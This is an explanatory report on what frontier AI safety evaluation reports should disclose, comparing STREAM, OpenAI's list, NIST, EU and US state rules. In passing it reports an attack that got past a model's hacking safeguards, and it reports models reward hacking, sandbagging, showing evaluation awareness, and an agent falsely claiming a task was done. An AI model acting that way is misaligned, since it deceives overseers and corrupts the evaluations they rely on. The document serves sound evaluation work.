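# What a frontier model safety evaluation report should disclose

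## What a safety evaluation report is and why a score alone says little

A model report is the document in which an AI developer publishes its tests of a model and its judgement of the model's risks. Developers also call it a system card, a model card or a safety card. It normally comes out with the model, though the text may change later. OpenAI (2026) amended its report on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, at least twice that month, once to note that it had updated some of the tests. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and research groups, also publish reports, and developers often summarise those findings in their own. These reports are meant to let people who did not run the tests judge a company's safety claims. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that governments and other outsiders need this evidence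 to avoid both too much caution and too little.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model, describing its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people, such as by age, sex or skin type. That template had no dedicated place for safety tests, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out. The documents have since become much longer. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

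### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Evaluators design it around a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and what the AI model would contribute. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several methods that require increasing resources. The least demanding is to compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. Evaluators can also test one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. Or they can simulate a long stretch of the attack, give only some of the novices access to the model, and measure the difference in success rates.

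Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitors and blocks that limit what a model or product will do. A safeguard test largely assumes the model has a capability and measures how hard that capability is to access. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5, its experts found one attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. A refusal is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the evaluators want to measure, so developers often run capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards.

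Behaviour tests examine whether a model tends to deceive users, overstep its permissions or evade oversight when nobody has asked for harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The overview also reports that Astra had more dangerous hacking ability than its predecessor and that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A reader who saw only the behaviour result would misjudge the release. Methods for behaviour tests are also the least settled, and OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should conduct them.

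It also matters who ran a test. Developers have the easiest access to unreleased versions, training data and the model's reasoning, but they also have a product to sell. Outside evaluators are more independent but rely on the developer for access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, discloses that Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and engaged outsiders for some. Independent checks of the same result are rare across the field. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public results on AI benchmarks in general, not only safety tests, and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

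### From a score to a release decision

Several developers have published policies that connect test results to decisions. These policies name capability thresholds, which are capabilities that would be too dangerous without protections, and the protections the company will apply once a model reaches a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model. A Critical model could open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during its development.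 An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and its advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened isolation, widened monitoring, strengthened protections against misuse, and released the model. After such a finding, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so readers need at least as much detail about the safeguard tests as about the capability tests.

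Deciding whether a score means that a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that pairs thresholds with planned protections, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one. Its report on Mythos 5.1 illustrates this. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applied the matching protections. It also concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, relying heavily on experts' observations that the model's original ideas were weak and its strategic judgement poor.

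To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer needs a rule-out threshold, a score below which evaluators conclude with high confidence that the capability is absent. Anthropic's 0.80 mark would not serve as one without a good argument that a model scoring 0.79 could not help an attacker.

### One agent test from start to finish

Many of the most important tests now involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. In a hypothetical test of hacking ability, evaluators set up three virtual computers on a closed network, hide a secret string of characters on the third, and instruct a model to retrieve it. The machines, their files, the network and its rules make up the test environment. In other tests, the environment also includes simulated people, who might answer the model's emails.

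A language model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries during a task. The harness sends the model instructions and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a command, such as a scan of the network. The harness runs the command and returns the result, and this loop may repeat for hundreds of turns. In a long run, the record can become too large for the model to handle at once, so some harnesses condense it to keep the useful parts. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks with a harness that did this, so a plainer one would have made the model look weaker.

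Before the run, the evaluators decide how much autonomy the model has, meaning what it may do without a person's help or approval. Here it may run any command on the three machines and gets no hints. The evaluators also set its budget, which limits the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), turns, attempts, time and money it may use. Elicitation is their effort to get the model's strongest performance through better prompts, tools and harnesses and a larger budget.

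The run ends when the model submits a string or uses up its budget. A scorer, in this case a few lines of code, compares the string with the hidden one and records a pass or a fail. In other tests the scorer is a person or a second AI model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a scorer that checked only the agent's last message would record a pass. Evaluators repeat the procedure over a set of tasks, often several times per task, and the share of passes is the score.

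### What "30% of 40 tasks" leaves open

Suppose a model report carries the headline "the model solved 30% of 40 tasks", meaning 12 passes and 28 failures. Bare numbers like this are common. Reuel and colleagues examined roughly 102,000 benchmark results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings or the prompt. A reader cannot learn any of the following from the headline alone, so the report should disclose each one.

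- What the tasks stand for. They might be break-ins to well-defended servers or exercises from a student course. Without the threat model, nobody can connect 30% to a harm, or know whether it lies above or below a rule-out threshold.
- Whether 30% is a lot. That takes a baseline, a comparison score, usually from human experts or novices. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, which sounds mediocre until one learns from Anthropic that the experts averaged 0.221.
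- Which model the evaluators tested. It could have been the final version or an earlier one, with safeguards or without. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have dragged the results down.
- How hard they tried. In a UK AI Security Institute test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the top. A score from the smaller budget would have been a lower bound, and a poor one.
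- How much of the work was the model's own. If a person approved each command or supplied a hint at the hard step, the 12 passes belong partly to that person.
- Whether the model would act the same way outside the test. The environment may have been far simpler than a real network. There may also have been evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. The research group Apollo gave GPT-5.5 tests in which high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of such awareness in 52% of the samples.
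- Whether the passes and failures are genuine. Some passes may come from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a shortcut that does not show the ability in question. The evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, and cut the figure to about 6 after discounting such shortcuts. Others may come from contamination, where the tasks or answers were in the training data or the model found them during the test. Among the failures there may be broken tasks that no one could solve, or sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance of a model in a test.
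- Whether a second run would give 30% again, and what "solved" means. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts: it has about a 42% chance of passing three times out of three. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 98%. Either figure could appear in a report as the success rate.
- What customers and attackers will actually face. The released product may have filters the tested version lacked, or tools and budgets that the test never allowed.
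- What the evaluators left out, and whether anyone disagreed with their reading. Some details would help an attacker and should stay private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent party instead and print its attestation, a statement that it has seen the withheld information.

None of this makes the 30% false. It could be an alarming result or a trivial one, and the headline is compatible with both.

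### A good report, a good test and a safe model

Full disclosure would answer those questions but would not improve the test. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard assesses the reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions about risk. In one Anthropic test, for example, the model designs DNA fragments that could slip past the screening used by DNA suppliers. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, well short of the ten needed even for the lower level of concern. Anthropic published this figure along with its doubts about the test. The automatic scorer may reject workable designs and pass some that would yield no functioning virus, and the company intends to retire the test. Anthropic reported the result well, but the test is weak, so the low score offers little reassurance.

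The safety of a model is also separate from the quality of its testing and reporting. A developer can run excellent tests, describe them fully and find that its model is dangerous. A thin report with low scores may describe a harmless model or one whose evaluators used a poor harness and stopped early, and the reader cannot tell which.

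## What standards and laws ask for, and what published reports contain

Developers still decide most of what goes into a model report. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law that requires some disclosure, and California and New York followed in 2025. These laws require developers to publish only summaries, and the fullest European reports go to a regulator. Since 2025, researchers, companies and governments have also published detailed standards for reporting safety tests, but these are voluntary.

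### STREAM and its 28 criteria

STREAM is the most detailed of the voluntary standards. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance (three criteria) covers the capability and threat model behind the test, the scores that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent, and a sample question with its answer.
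- Test construction, grading and scoring (nine) covers the number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and the people or AI model that did the grading.
- Model elicitation (three) covers the version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and other methods that evaluators used to get strong performance.
- Model performance (three) covers summary scores, uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under different test conditions.
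- Baseline performance (five) covers the human experts' qualifications, scores and working conditions. If there is no human baseline, the report must explain why and offer another comparison.
- Results interpretation (five) covers the developer's conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, the model's likely improvement in the near future, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

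At most 23 of these criteria normally apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three cover grading by people and three cover grading by an AI model. Similarly, the baseline group has three criteria for tests with a human comparison and two for tests without one.

Each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level. On review time, for example, a developer meets the minimum by saying something about how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release. Full credit requires a rough figure, such as a number of days. On elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including how the evaluators prompted the model and what tools it had. For full credit, the developer must describe these methods in detail and add the resource limits, the sampling settings and how the evaluators designed the prompts.

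A reviewer gives 1 point if the report contains the whole minimum and all or most of the full-credit details, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 if it does not meet the minimum. Extra detail generally cannot make up for a gap in the minimum. Reviewers score each test separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they apply once to the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion. They included the half-point to recognise reporting that is incomplete but still useful.

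STREAM's criteria are specific to make them harder to meet with empty statements. For example, STREAM requires the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key and any checks on their work, because a developer could meet a vague requirement to "describe how the test was developed" with an uninformative sentence. Applying the criteria still takes some judgement, so five people graded two recent model reports with a near-final version, and the team then clarified the wording where needed.

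STREAM counts only information in the model report itself. For example, a report fails the criterion on human scores if it leaves out experts' scores that the benchmark's designers published in their own paper. McCaslin and colleagues chose this rule so that readers would find the evidence in one place and important details would not be missed. A low STREAM score can therefore reflect poor compilation as well as secrecy. A developer can fix poor compilation, but not secrecy, by copying a few sentences from a published paper.

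STREAM v1 covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons. It is not sufficient for studies that compare people working with and without AI help, or for open-ended attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. McCaslin and colleagues planned to update it and expected that extending it to areas such as hacking would be fairly straightforward, but no later version or extension appears to exist. For tests of agents, STREAM requires developers to describe the tools, the harness, the criteria for success and, in outline, the environment in which the model acted. But none of its 28 criteria is about reward hacking, contamination or evaluation awareness, any of which can make an agent's score misleading.

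### OpenAI's list for tests of agents

The disclosure list that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers much of what STREAM leaves out. OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators and as a contribution to national and international standards. It has six items, all subject to security and confidentiality:

1. The claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates the most a model can do, or tests safeguards.
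2. The content of the test, in enough detail for readers to understand what skills, behaviours or failures it examines.
3. The tested system, including the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness and the safeguards.
4. The budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost.
5. The elicitation methods, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim.
6. The validity checks, meaning how evaluators looked for reward hacking, evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

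The claim comes first because the right setup depends on it. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators need the strongest credible harness and the budget a capable user would have. To compare two models fairly, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if a custom setup would have helped one model more. A low score from a standard harness might therefore show that one model performs worse than another, but not that either is harmless.

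OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5. An attacker who can keep trying would pay about $250 per break-in on average. Whether that is alarming depends on the threat model, but readers could not work out the cost from the 2% success rate alone.

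The list omits a human baseline, a measure of statistical uncertainty and a threshold set in advance. It also leaves out the developer's side of the decision, such as how long staff had to study the results and whether any of them disagreed. That is understandable in advice to outside evaluators, who may not know these things. But a developer that followed only this list in its own report could describe its tests well and still leave readers unable to judge how it decided from the results to release the model.

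### Guidance from governments

The US government's main contribution is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and took comments on the draft until March 31. It still appears to be a draft, since a guide published in July by an international network of government AI institutes linked to the initial version.

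The draft has nine practices, which run from choosing a test's objectives to reporting the results. It advises evaluators to consider giving results for individual tasks as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. Researchers at Princeton University go through the draft practice by practice in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They report that it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and they support such releases. But they think repeated runs should be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Two models with the same average score can behave very differently if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

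For agents, the draft also covers the harness, the conditions for ending a run, and limits on tokens, time and cost. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that promotes independent credentials for AI agents, praises this part but criticises the lack of guidance on repeating tests after a model or its harness changes. The complaint is fair, because companies update these products often. NIST is separately drafting templates for public documents about AI systems. It released an initial version in July 2026 and invited comments until September 16.

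The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the United States and the United Kingdom. Its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide excludes tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow all of it without explaining what a score means for risk.

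The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who improve their prompts by trial and error to use different tasks for the final score, because the prompts may work only on the tasks used to refine them. It suggests looking closely at 2 to 5 tasks, using 70–80% of the test to refine the setup, and keeping 20–30% for the final result. On a test with 40 tasks, this would leave only 8 to 12 for the reported score, which is very few for a precise estimate. The network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks matters more than the share.

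Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, the model version, the company that hosted the model, and whether safeguards were on. If the model's output during the test included a statement that it was being evaluated, they should report that with the results. Much of the remaining advice is about keeping records, such as complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs. These records may not appear in the final report.

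Canada's innovation department (ISED), part of the same network, has addressed publication more directly. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the minimum as the test's purpose, its method, the model and settings, the limitations with statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Neither STREAM nor OpenAI's list has a general requirement to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosing them would help readers when, for example, an evaluator depends on the developer for income or future access.

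### How the standards compare

The main differences are in the disclosures that matter most for agents and released products. In the NIST column, "no separate practice" means none of the nine practices is devoted to the subject, though the draft may mention it elsewhere.

| Disclosure | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | List by OpenAI | Draft by NIST | Guide by the International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
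| Claim or purpose | Yes, with the threat model and meaningful score ranges | Yes, as one of three kinds of claim | Yes | Yes |
| Test content | Yes, with a sample question | Yes | Yes, with results for individual tasks to be considered | Partly, as records of what the test measures |
| Model and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the hosting company |
| Budget | For full credit | Yes, including cost | Yes, for agents | Partly: reasoning effort and number of attempts |
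| Autonomy granted | Partly: tools and harness | Partly: tools and harness | Partly: harness and stopping conditions | Tests of agents are out of scope |
| Realism | For full credit: major differences from real-world capability | Partly: how closely the test reflects the claim | Partly: as a principle of test design | Partly: as a principle of test design |
| Validity checks | Partly: grading quality and refusals | Yes | Yes, as part of debugging | Yes, as part of debugging |
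| Baseline | Yes, or a reason for its absence | Not listed | No separate practice | Recommended for some purposes |
| Uncertainty | Yes, with the number of runs | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreements | Yes | Not listed | No separate practice | Interpretation is out of scope |
| Product restrictions | Partly: whether the tested version and its safeguards matched the release | Partly: safeguards on the tested system | No separate practice | Partly: safeguards on the tested model |

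Autonomy has the weakest coverage in the table. STREAM and OpenAI's list both cover the model's tools, but neither has an item for whether a person approved the model's actions or gave it hints. If one evaluator let a model act freely and another gave it the same tools but checked every command, both evaluators could satisfy the two standards with the same description.

These documents also contain little about product restrictions. To meet the STREAM criteria, a developer must identify differences between the tested model and the released one, including any safeguards missing from the test. The developer may not have to describe limits on who can use the product, how much they can use it, or which tools they can connect to it. None of these documents is therefore a complete checklist for a model report. STREAM and OpenAI's list together include most of what a report should disclose, but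 the writer would still need to add the model's permissions and the product's access limits.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places safety obligations on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these obligations by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show compliance by other means. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

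Companies that sign the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the European market. Under Commitment 7, they must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, they must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. They must also include the results of relevant evaluations, descriptions of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, comparisons to human baselines where applicable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office check for itself whether a test was easy, unrealistic or badly scored.

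Appendix 3 of the chapter sets standards for the tests themselves. It requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. A result is internally valid if it comes from what the test is supposed to measure and not from a flaw in the setup, and externally valid if it holds outside the test. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the company's expected uses of the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company that tested with a basic harness while attackers had much better ones would not meet this standard, however clearly it described the harness. Here the Code goes further than STREAM, which covers only reporting.

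Signatories must normally also use qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, one for models already shown to be comparably safe and one for companies that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

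The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. EU confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, and the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only if that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with details that would weaken their safeguards. The document a company submits to the AI Office is therefore separate from the model report on its website, even when both describe the same tests. The regulator may have details that the public version omits, but outsiders cannot assume so, and they cannot check the company's reasoning against evidence they have not seen.

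The obligations have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a transparency report on their websites when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, along with any general restrictions or conditions on use, which are among the subjects that the voluntary standards cover least.

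Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In each transparency report, they must summarise their assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not specify harnesses, budgets, baselines or measures of uncertainty, so a short summary with few numbers could plausibly comply. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

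Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of the redaction and explain why they made it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers should at least be able to tell that something is missing, which they often cannot do with a voluntary report.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

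The rules in both states and the EU also cover models that a company uses internally, which might be more capable than anything it has released. In California, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not require them to publish it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a common format for internal-use reports under all three sets of rules. A shared format could save companies work and help regulators compare reports. Outsiders would benefit only if companies or regulators chose to publish them.

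### What published reports contain

The most systematic evidence on what published reports contain about chemical and biological tests comes from an October 2025 audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three partly because the reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little about chemical and biological testing for a useful comparison.

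For most of the tests, two analysts independently checked the report against each criterion and recorded their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent check on whether the standard asks for the right things. The companies could not have written their reports to meet STREAM, because they published them before it existed.

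Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria after combining the alternatives. For each one, they took the best score earned by any test in the three reports. Sixteen criteria were met at least partly in at least one report, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven, even at the minimum level.

The figure of 16 out of 23 describes a hypothetical report that combines the best parts of all three. The actual reports did considerably worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. On versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse, so each could have improved its report by copying a competitor's practice.

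The seven unmet criteria are more worrying, since no company had shown how to meet them. They included a sample question from the test, a full account of the elicitation, and a specific statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without a sample question, readers have to trust the developer about how difficult and relevant the test is. Without a full account of the elicitation, they cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a poor attempt to draw out its abilities. And if a developer doesn't state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, it can fit that conclusion to any results.

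The audit is more than a year old, and later reports contain some of the disclosures it checked for. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, at least one developer had described flexible token limits in its hacking tests and given results over five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 included score thresholds, an expert baseline and the model version behind several biology scores. If OpenAI applies its disclosure list to its own reports, that would address much of the gap in what they disclose about elicitation.

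These individual examples do not show that reporting has improved overall. To establish that, someone would have to score every relevant test in the newest reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as the 2025 audit did. They would also have to record which version of each report they used, because STREAM counts only what is in the report itself, and edits like those OpenAI made to its GPT-6 Astra report can change the score.

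## Stating the claim and the scope of the tests

OpenAI's disclosure list begins with the claim, and a report should too, because the same result can support very different conclusions. Take the headline "the model solved 30% of 40 tasks" again, and suppose each task is a break-in to a small test network. The 12 successes could be evidence for any of these statements:

- **Capability:** "With the best setup we could build, the model broke into 12 of 40 networks."
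- **Comparison:** "With the same setup, the model broke into 12 networks and its predecessor into 7."
- **Safeguards:** "With the released product's safeguards on, expert attackers got the model to break into 12 of 40 networks."

In the capability claim, 12 is a minimum, since a better setup might raise it. In the comparison, the gap of five matters more than either number. In the safeguard claim, the safeguards have failed each time the model succeeds.

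### Why evidence for one claim does not support another

A fixed setup makes a comparison fair, but it does not test either model at its best. To estimate the length of tasks that models can complete, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models it reports together. It retested models when it added tasks and changed its software. OpenAI cites this as good practice because readers can attribute a difference in scores to the models.

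A capability score is also not, by itself, a comparison between models. If a developer builds a special harness for its new model and compares the result with the old model's score from a plain harness, some of the apparent progress may come from the harness. OpenAI recommends labelling such a result as a comparison of whole systems.

Evidence about safeguards is separate from evidence about capability. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, differ only in their safeguards. If Fable 5.1 blocked every request in a biology test, the result would not show how much Mythos 5.1 could help a vetted user, or how much Fable 5.1 could help someone who got past the filters. A safeguard claim must also specify the attacker. OpenAI warns that a test with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts, while a test that gives attackers an unrealistic budget can overstate the danger.

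Two short reports by METR are good examples of stating the claim first. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) names two claims: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR adds that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Readers therefore cannot reasonably cite the report as evidence on either point.

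In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) separates how the model compares with another model from what it can do. METR believed it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of a strong result on one AI research task and information from Anthropic. It was less certain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. A reader who saw only the first conclusion might wrongly infer that full automation was likely.

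### From the threat model to the test

Once the claim is clear, the report should explain what harm the test bears on. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. The group's main barrier is specialised laboratory technique, so doctoral-level advice on it would be worrying. A test of troubleshooting failed experiments therefore suits this threat model better than a test of textbook facts, which the group could look up.

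Different threat models need different tests. Anthropic's threat model for known weapons involves people with basic technical training. Its threat model for novel weapons involves a well-resourced team that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A high score on virology questions is relevant to the first threat model but much less relevant to the second, since a well-resourced team could hire virologists. Anthropic therefore used other tests for novel weapons. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measurements of an unknown property, predicts the measurements for new sequences, and then designs sequences that should score highly.

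The report also has to explain how the tested ability relates to the harm. Anthropic justifies the RNA test by saying that designing new sequences is an early step in many routes to a weapon, so progress there increases several risks at once. It calls the test "necessary but insufficient". Readers can therefore treat a poor score as reassuring, but a good score would leave most of the question about harm unanswered.

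Sometimes the link between a test and the claim it supports needs more defence than the test itself. In a planning exercise for the Mythos 5.1 report, five biologists with PhDs worked with AI experts to protect a crop against an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams had plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is good evidence that the model can narrow gaps in expertise when planning a crop defence. Applying it to weapons requires assuming that planning an attack draws on similar skills and has similar obstacles. That may well be true, but a report should state the assumption so that biologists can dispute it.

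### The number, format and choice of tasks

A report should give the number of tasks and, for agents, the number of subtasks or another measure of size. Anthropic's long virology evaluation, for instance, has only two tasks. Each covers a complex process from end to end, but they cannot represent the full range of ways to make a pathogen.

If evaluators ran only part of a longer test, readers need to know how many tasks the full test has and how the evaluators chose the ones they ran. Suppose our 40 networks came from a set of 200, and the evaluators chose them because an older model had failed on all 40. The 30% would then understate how well the model would do on the full set. A random sample would not have this problem. Selecting the tasks closest to the threat model can improve a test, but the score can then no longer be compared with published scores on the full test.

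The answer format can matter as much as the questions. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

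Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. If so, the tie at 59% was a poor basis for a claim comparing them, because it hid real progress. OpenAI disclosed the format, and it could hardly have mentioned departing from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after OpenAI's report. But OpenAI could have warned that an easier format might hide improvement. In the same report, it clearly explained why another test, on laboratory protocols, had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

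Anthropic disclosed a smaller change to the virology test in its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1. It had updated the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and it published scores from both versions for two earlier models. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and then 0.55, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. Because it published both sets of scores, readers can see that the test is unsuitable for ranking these two models, even though both scored far above the expert average.

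### A representative example

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, some about specific steps in making one. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or precise technical guidance. A high score on recall would be much less alarming than a high score on planning, and the report did not include a sample question that would have shown which skill was tested.

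Developers have good reason to hesitate before publishing a test question, because it might help an attacker or end up in training data and spoil the test. Redaction can address the first concern. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genetic change and the procedure, but keep the question's structure and the approximate length of each removed passage. The reader can still tell that a good answer requires a long, detailed protocol. Publishing only one question out of 33 limits the second concern, because the other 32 stay private.

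The example should also be representative. McCaslin and colleagues note that their redacted question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Without such a note, a developer could make a high score look harmless by showing its easiest question, or make a low score look respectable by showing its hardest.

Anthropic's more recent reporting has improved only partly. The Mythos 5.1 report does not include a sample virology question and refers readers to earlier reports for details of its older tests. It does describe the RNA test, including what data the model received and what it had to produce, in enough detail for a specialist to judge its difficulty. For such a long task, a full description may be more useful than a sample.

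### What the tests leave out

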